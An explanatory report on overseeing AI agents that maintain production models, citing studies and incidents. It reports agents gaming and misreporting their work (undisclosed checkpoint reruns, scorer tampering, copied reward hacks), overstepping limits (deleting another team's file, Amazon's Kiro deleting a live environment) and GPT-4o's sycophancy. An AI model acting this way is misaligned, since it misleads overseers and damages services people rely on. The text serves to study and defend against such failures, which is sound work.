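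A guardrail metric on response time during the search could have rejected the slowest candidates before they became part of the working version. The live test would still be necessary, because an offline test can't measure everything that affects how quickly a page appears. Guardrail metrics also cover only what somebody thought to include, and they are noisy. Ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will together block about 40% of harmless changes. Loosening their limits reduces false alarms but lets more harmful changes through.

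### When the agent's report is misleading

Agents can also misrepresent what they have done. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better method for further training a language model. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that both struggled and then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

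Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. After correcting for the reruns and for slower training, Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15% of the gain from a method published by human researchers, and found that Fable 5's technique had not improved performance. These results show that an agent can produce a misleading account from genuine scores. They come from one difficult research task, not routine maintenance, so they do not show how often a maintenance agent would mislead its supervisors.

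The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, measures cheating more broadly. It runs agents through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing other boundaries, so these percentages are not rates of false reporting. In one example, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

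The rates also depend on the test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same test software, and warned that prompts can affect the result. Gray Swan found a rate of only 1.1% for a later model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The difference could come from the model, the tasks or the definition of cheating, so a bank should test its own agent on its own kind of work.

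Even a low rate of cheating can matter when the loop keeps only the changes that pass. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes and 0.8% of them depend on cheating. If all of those pass, along with 4% of the rest, the working version gains eight changes that depend on cheating and about 40 that don't, so one accepted change in six depends on cheating.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. People and model judges can also miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts so that software can detect when an agent takes one. A bank could do something similar by leaving a fake file of test answers where its agent can find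 it and setting an alarm to go off if the agent opens it.

The most direct remedy is to have separate software compute the scores, as NetEase does. This stops an agent from inventing a result or rewriting the test, but it would not have exposed the repeated runs in Epoch AI's experiment, because those scores were real. To expose repeated runs, the software also has to log every attempt, including failures, and show the reviewer the number of attempts. Limiting the agent's permissions is a better defence against it deleting another team's file, since the model's scores would not reveal the deletion.

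Agents that learn from a shared log can copy the cheats recorded in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the shared record of past work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Systems in which agents consult a shared history, such as YouTube's, should therefore move detected cheats out of that history and into a separate log for people.

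### Refusing promotion when evidence is missing

Zhang and colleagues propose that the software should not add a candidate to the working version until it has noise measurements from repeat runs that match the current setup. NetEase had not implemented this safeguard. In the audited configuration, it would have blocked every KEEP because no matching measurements existed, and somebody would have had to do the repeat runs before the search could continue.

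The same rule could cover missing guardrail results, an incomplete log of attempts or a test set that the agent might have read. It doesn't help when the evidence is complete but wrong, such as a precisely measured gain on a poor objective. It can also delay an urgent repair. If a new kind of fraud is costing the bank money every hour, waiting for a second training run may do more harm than releasing an imperfect model. The bank could let a named person make an exception, as long as the change record lists the missing evidence and the agent does not use the new version as its baseline until the tests are complete.

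## What human review catches and misses

Most of the systems described so far leave the decision to a person when the evidence for a change is incomplete. That helps only if the person notices what the tests missed. In experiments, people sometimes do, but they also approve many faults while confident that they have checked properly.

### The case for a human approver

Automated tests measure only what somebody chose to measure, but a person can notice that something important is missing. Meta's engineers noticed such a gap when they replaced their search agents' first objective. No test would have prompted the change, because the agents were succeeding by that objective.

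People also know things that nobody has written down, such as the campaigns and regulatory freezes that Tencent's operators took into account. An analyst at the bank may have heard that it is about to buy a smaller lender, which would make this a bad month to fit the fraud model more closely to existing customers. A manager can also decide that the bank already blocks too many honest payments and refuse further changes outright, whereas an agent told to reduce missed fraud will keep proposing them for as long as it runs.

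A person's mistakes may differ from a model's. If two checks each catch 60% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. Two language models may well miss the same faults, so adding a person to a model can catch more faults than adding a second model with the same catch rate.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with a team of AI agents. At one point, the person noticed that the measurements had shifted from a layered structure towards a hexagonal one. Two of the agents then found and corrected a bias in how the team was choosing its measurements. The person's errors were mostly slips, such as misreading a status. The person caught the problem in only 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and almost never made the repair. But these percentages give a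 typing slip the same weight as a bias that could spoil the whole experiment.

### Why the ability to intervene fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it can't handle, but people need the routine work to keep their skills and their sense of how the system is behaving. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more the automation can do, the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails.

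An engineer who retrains a bank's fraud model by hand every month learns that labels for foreign payments arrive late and that December transactions differ from those in other months. After three years of approving an agent's retrainings instead, that engineer has to judge an unusual candidate model without recent practice at retraining, and a successor may never have retrained the model by hand.

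Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can affect people who have kept their skills. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at a rate of 3.9%. These rates are low, perhaps because everyone had to commit to an answer first. The cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

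The experiment covered only people who followed bad advice. In maintenance, people are at least as likely to overlook a problem because the machine never mentioned it. If an agent's summary leaves out how a change affects business accounts, for example, the reviewer may not think to ask about it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A bank should likewise expect its reviewers to correct fewer mistakes if they can approve an AI system's decision with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

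Agents often ask for permission many times in one session, and people gradually stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. An agent's good performance makes it worse, because a reviewer who has seen forty sound changes in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

### What reviewers caught in experiments

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

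Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check, so this was not simple laziness. But the extra step was often the wrong one, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the fault because the balance should be zero, while tests with only ordinary charges will not expose it, however many are run. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise what it meant.

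Programming skill seemed to help, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since reviewers needed skill in the work itself rather than practice in supervising it.

After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people faced those 11 defects, so the true drop may be much smaller.

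The overall rate of 39% is not a reliable estimate for other work, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks and all the tasks were short exercises.

Review helped more in an experiment with a different kind of decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for categories such as spending money or deleting something.

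People who had to approve each action blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreach than the rules did (95% interval 8 to 32). The published counts imply that they stopped about 60% of it, all of which would have gone ahead without a check, and approved the other 40%. The model blocked about six points less than people did, but this is little evidence that people were better because the intervals are so wide.

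The rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", then approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. A maintenance agent instructed to ask whenever a change might be risky could produce the same result, with approvals in the change record that provide little protection.

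Better displays may do little to make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants looked for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. They found errors faster and felt more confident with a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

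In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Because the number of developers also grew, the total number of proposed changes tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

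| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers with twice the load probably read less carefully, though an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading.

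Despite this, the share of changes that undid an earlier one (reversions) fell slightly. One possible explanation is that the lost human reviews had been catching little that tests and AI reviewers would miss. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

Reversions are a weak measure of faults because somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than repair it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold over the same period, but the data do not show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they could not tell whether the fix touched the same files. Reversions also don't measure how much damage a fault did, or whether working code has become harder to maintain. Even when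 the share of changes reverted is steady, more changes mean more faults, and reversions per developer rose by about 40%.

The measure is even weaker for models that the bank updates often. If a version is slightly worse, the bank usually replaces it with the next one before the losses show, so nobody reverts it.

Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Among the heavily automated contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early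 2024 to below 30%.

### Whether oversight can work at all

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued that lawmakers were relying on human review without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval.

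Green was writing about government decisions, but a bank can make the same mistake. It may accept a riskier maintenance agent because an engineer approves every change, without having tested how many faults the engineer catches.

Later researchers accept much of this criticism and try to specify when oversight can succeed. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to change the outcome. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a signature alone is not enough. They also divide the work among people who correct single outputs as they appear, others who study results over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. At the bank, the engineer who approves a change therefore need not catch everything, because a colleague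 who reads the quarterly figures may easily notice a loss of accuracy too small to see in one release. The framework is a proposal, though, and has not yet been shown to work in practice.

Mitchell and colleagues argue, more pessimistically, that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. In their position paper, they rely on other people's research and report no experiment of their own. Some of that research is only loosely related, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful.

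One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions and asks people to authorise them as it goes. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an explanation can be wrong, or can lead the reader to settle on an opinion too early, and that no display helps someone worn out by a long session. A third is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. They respond that developers train those agents partly on the preferences of the same fallible reviewers.

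The experiments support part of this argument, since interface changes made people more confident but no more accurate. Dissanayake's participants improved within a single session, which supports the view that people can adapt. However, they had just learned which faults they had missed, and a maintenance reviewer may wait months for that feedback or never get it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure a loss of skill, so the evidence for that part of the argument comes mainly from other kinds of automation.

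### Where to spend limited attention

A team that can't review every change well has to choose between reading all of them quickly and reading some of them properly. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that engineers who hurry through all 1,000 changes catch 60% of the faults. They would catch 12 and miss eight.

Now suppose the engineers carefully review only the riskiest fifth. These 200 changes contain 70% of the faults, or 14, and careful review catches 85% of those, or about 12. The two that reviewers miss and the six in the 800 unread changes again make a total of about eight missed faults. The effort could also be the same, since 1,000 reviews of six minutes and 200 reviews of half an hour both take 100 hours.

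The result depends heavily on how well the team can tell which changes are risky:

| Review | Faults caught | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried, all 1,000 changes | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Careful, 200 changes with 50% of the faults | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Careful, 200 changes with 70% of the faults | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Careful, 200 changes with 90% of the faults | 15.3 | 4.7 |

Careful review of the riskiest fifth also reduces the cost of missed faults if the faults there are the most expensive. Suppose each of them costs the bank $50,000 and each of the others $5,000. Hurried review of all the changes then misses faults costing about $292,000, and careful review of the riskiest fifth misses faults costing $135,000, though the number of missed faults is nearly the same. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth may also help reviewers stay vigilant, because about one in 14 of the changes they see has a fault,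 compared with one in 50 when they review all the changes.

Someone has to rank the changes by risk. The bank could carefully review every change to the fraud model's objective, its blocking threshold or the agent's permissions, along with any candidate whose decisions differ from the baseline's on more than a set share of payments. AI can also help with ranking. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used it to prioritise their attention between changes, and 13% to choose between pull requests, the bundles in which developers submit their work. The agent that wrote a change should not rate its risk, for the same reason that it should not score its own tests.

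The bank should also review a random sample of the changes it rated as safe. A sample of 40 from the 800 would contain 0.3 faults on average, so it could show that the ranking is badly wrong but not that it is slightly off. The bank can still use software to test all 800.

### Keeping reviewers effective

The catch rates in this example are assumptions. A team can estimate its own by planting known faults among the changes it sends for review, one of many measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. Planted faults have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer may be good at spotting one kind of fault but miss nearly all of another, as in Dissanayake's tasks. The release software must also block every planted fault, including those the reviewer misses.

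Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed fault by giving the reviewer a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use them to rate staff. Reviewers who expect that might keep each change open for longer without reading any more of it.

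Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. At the bank, a reviewer could look at a candidate's results for each customer group and write down "release" or "reject" before opening the agent's recommendation. For new code, the reviewer could read the requirements and write one test that a faulty version would fail. Such a test might have been enough in the refund task. This approach takes longer, and users may dislike it, since there is some evidence that people prefer systems that make them think less.

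People need to keep doing some of the work to preserve their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, with enforced breaks from long sessions. Once a quarter, an engineer at the bank might diagnose a fault and retrain the fraud model without the agent, then rehearse stopping a release. This takes a few days a year and ensures that somebody at the bank can take over if the agent fails.

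Human review doesn't help if the reviewer can't say no. If a release goes ahead automatically when nobody has answered within an hour, the reviewer is on the loop, even if the procedure says "in the loop". Pressure to approve can have the same effect as being unable to reject. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its success in merged changes, so every rejection moved it further from its goal. Mitchell and colleagues advise removing such targets for reviewers and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

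Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation and on how people make decisions. A team that adopts them for maintenance should use its planted faults to test which ones raise the catch rate.

### Loosening review in stages

A team can also start with strict review and relax it as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system prescribes only creams and other topical treatments from an approved list, and only to adults without severe acne.

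ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the physicians' role changes. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, on a daily basis. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The state's permission lasts 12 months and is expressly not an endorsement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

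Reviewing 100 prescriptions can reliably reveal only frequent errors. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, there would be a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first 100. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes do limited harm and a physician can correct them, but 100 approvals would be weak evidence of safety for a medicine with dangerous side effects.

Reducing human review is safer when each step depends on results as well as the number of cases reviewed. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion can move to monthly random samples only after physicians agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. These thresholds are demanding. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription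 refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the early results of a third pilot, run by Doctronic, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, which is below both thresholds. However, the sample was small, and the physicians worked for the company.

Physician agreement is an imperfect pass mark for the AI. A physician who disagrees may be wrong, and one who sees the AI's choice first may agree out of automation bias. The agreement rate would be more reliable if physicians wrote their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

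The bank could treat its maintenance agent the same way, approving the first 100 changes individually, reviewing the next 500 in daily batches and then checking weekly samples. Changes to the objective or permissions should always require approval, because a single bad one could do too much damage. The bank should also return to the first stage after a serious fault, or when a supplier replaces the language model behind the agent, since the good record would then belong to a different model.

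## Outages and faulty updates: what the published accounts show

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss a fault, but not what a missed fault does to a large service. Companies seldom publish detailed accounts of such failures, and those that do choose what to include. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described at least one such failure since April 2025. AI tools were involved in two of Amazon's failures, but the services that failed were a billing tool and a shop, not AI models. The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic arose during the maintenance of language models, in which people made the main decisions.

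### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool for tracking cloud spending, stopped working in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the servers and settings the service ran on. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

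In its public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

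Both accounts can be true. The newspaper's sources described the action that stopped the service, and Amazon explained why nothing prevented it. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The outage would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, or if the role's excess permissions had not allowed deletion.

An agent typically gets its permissions from the person who starts it. When an engineer logs in to a cloud service, the service issues credentials and checks every later command against the role attached to them. An agent running in the engineer's session uses the same credentials, so the service cannot distinguish its commands from the engineer's. If a bank's engineer can delete the payment history, an agent that uses the engineer's account to retrain the fraud model can delete it too.

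The agent's request for confirmation is a separate check, and users of such tools can often switch it off. The published accounts don't establish whether Kiro requested confirmation. If it did and somebody agreed, only the role's permissions could still have stopped the deletion.

Amazon is right that the role would have let anyone with it delete the environment. But an experienced engineer may have that permission for years and never use it, because deleting a live service to fix a fault is obviously drastic, whereas an agent may treat deletion as one repair among several. Permissions that were tolerable while only people used them can therefore become dangerous when an agent is given them, even if nobody changes the role.

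Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Amazon pressed its engineers to use AI tools and then blamed them for supervising the tools badly. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro. Quinn also criticises the description of the incident as affecting one region of 39, because the incident took down Cost Explorer for all of AWS's separate mainland China division.

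The Financial Times reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in another part of the company.

Ordinary automation can do more damage than an AI agent. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted services including Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

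### The outages at Amazon's shop

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a single week in early March 2026. NDTV describes two of them, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault produced about 1.6 million errors and lost Amazon 120,000 orders, and the documents listed the company's AI assistant Q as a contributing cause. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage after somebody deployed a change to the live site without following the formal documentation and approval process.

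The second outage led to over 50 times as many lost orders as the first, and the reported cause was a skipped check. For six hours, shoppers could not check out or see prices. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon at the time attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

The dispute is about how much AI contributed to these incidents. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the note's references to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many customers, and to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and someone had removed the reference to AI from the later one before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers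 would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder repeated this as fact.

In a statement disputing the Financial Times report, Amazon said that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, but did not specify which ones.

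The internal documents describe a 90-day "reset" in which Amazon tightened its rules for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. For each change, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction" and promised longer-term safeguards, some using fixed rules and some using agents.

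The reset doesn't necessarily contradict the denial. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports Amazon's position that junior engineers do not need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. The reset required extra approvals for all changes to critical systems, whether or not engineers used AI to make them.

Amazon's alleged plan for a sign-off rule on AI-assisted changes remains disputed, as does the reported trend. The draft note dated the start of the trend to the third quarter of 2025, but Amazon's denial covers only one week's outages, so even if correct, it would not settle whether the trend existed.

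In the incident that Amazon acknowledges, a person decided whether to follow the tool's advice, but the fault still occurred. A wiki page can stay online for years after the system it describes has changed, and an agent that summarises it may leave out the date that would have warned the reader. Amazon updated its internal guidance afterwards. It also admitted that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, which would have been a weakness wherever the advice came from.

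### An update that testers doubted

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had a single default personality for about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

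Invented numbers show how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on the main signal | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
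| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If the weight starts at 0.8 and two changes each lower it by 0.1, honesty still earns the higher reward after either change alone, but after both, flattery earns more and the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined update generally looked good, its safety evaluations did not block the update, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI's staff weighed the testers' vague doubt against the favourable results and released the update.

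The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on ratings. A model trained to get good ratings will probably do well in such a trial even if its answers are no more useful. The testers' doubts were less precise but not subject to this bias.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and internal monitoring that the model's flattery was a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days.

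OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates. It also decided that it could block a release based only on testers' impressions of problems with the model's behaviour, even when the user trial looks good. This rule would have given the doubts about GPT-4o more weight. It will also delay some good updates, and OpenAI does not estimate how many.

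### Faults that averages hid

Anthropic has published two post-mortems about its Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the software around the models, mainly in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Neither post-mortem attributes a faulty change to an AI agent.

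| What changed | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing of requests | August 5, 2025, until fixes from September 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones |
| Server settings | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers |
| Code that chooses the next token (a word or part of one) | Late August to September 4 or 12, 2025, depending on the model | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token |
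| Default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Code got worse |

In both periods, users complained before Anthropic's evaluations showed a fault. The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Different faults also affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

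The routing fault was hard to find because it affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first. If 95% of correctly routed answers were acceptable but only 70% of misrouted ones, the overall rate would have fallen from 95% to 94.8%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the bank's chatbot, detecting that fall would have taken about 94,000 graded answers, while comparing answers from the two kinds of server would have taken a dozen or so.

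On August 29, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with a change that did not involve the model. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

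The token fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in the compiler that translates the code for Google's chips. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on details such as whether a debugging tool was on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

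Anthropic used the usual checks: benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and release to small canary groups first. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules protected users but slowed the diagnosis by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations, began running them continuously on the live service, and added a test for unexpected characters.

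One of the faults of 2026 reached Claude Code users despite several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. To save computing costs, engineers wanted Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it discarded the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Finding the cause took over a week.

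Anthropic later gave the faulty change to two of its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how often AI review catches faults. It does suggest that an AI reviewer can miss a fault because it has too little of the surrounding code, which is easy to correct.

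Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort deliberately. In internal tests, the change made answers slightly worse and much faster, and Anthropic judged that users would accept the tradeoff. Many did not, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. Users could have raised the setting themselves, but most kept the default. An automated gate could have measured the changes in speed and quality precisely, but those measurements would not have determined which mattered more.

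Weeks of testing had shown no decline from the instruction to write shorter answers. During the investigation, a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions and removes lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a gradual release and a waiting period. More of Anthropic's staff now use the public version of Claude Code.

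### How well agents repair live services

An agent that could find and repair such faults within minutes would be valuable, but recent tests suggest that agents are much worse at repairing faults than at diagnosing them. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) injects a series of faults into running applications while an agent tries to group related alarms, locate each fault and repair it. Only one agent handled any fault from start to finish. On a demonstration online shop, it did so for one of 57 faults with the language model Kimi K2.5 and two of 59 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents got most of their points for grouping alarms and locating faults. With Kimi K2.5, some agents used around ten times as many tokens as the best one without a consistent advantage.

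Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates may already be too low. The gap between diagnosis and repair matters more, because an agent's good diagnoses don't show that it is safe to let the agent act. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites an experiment, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

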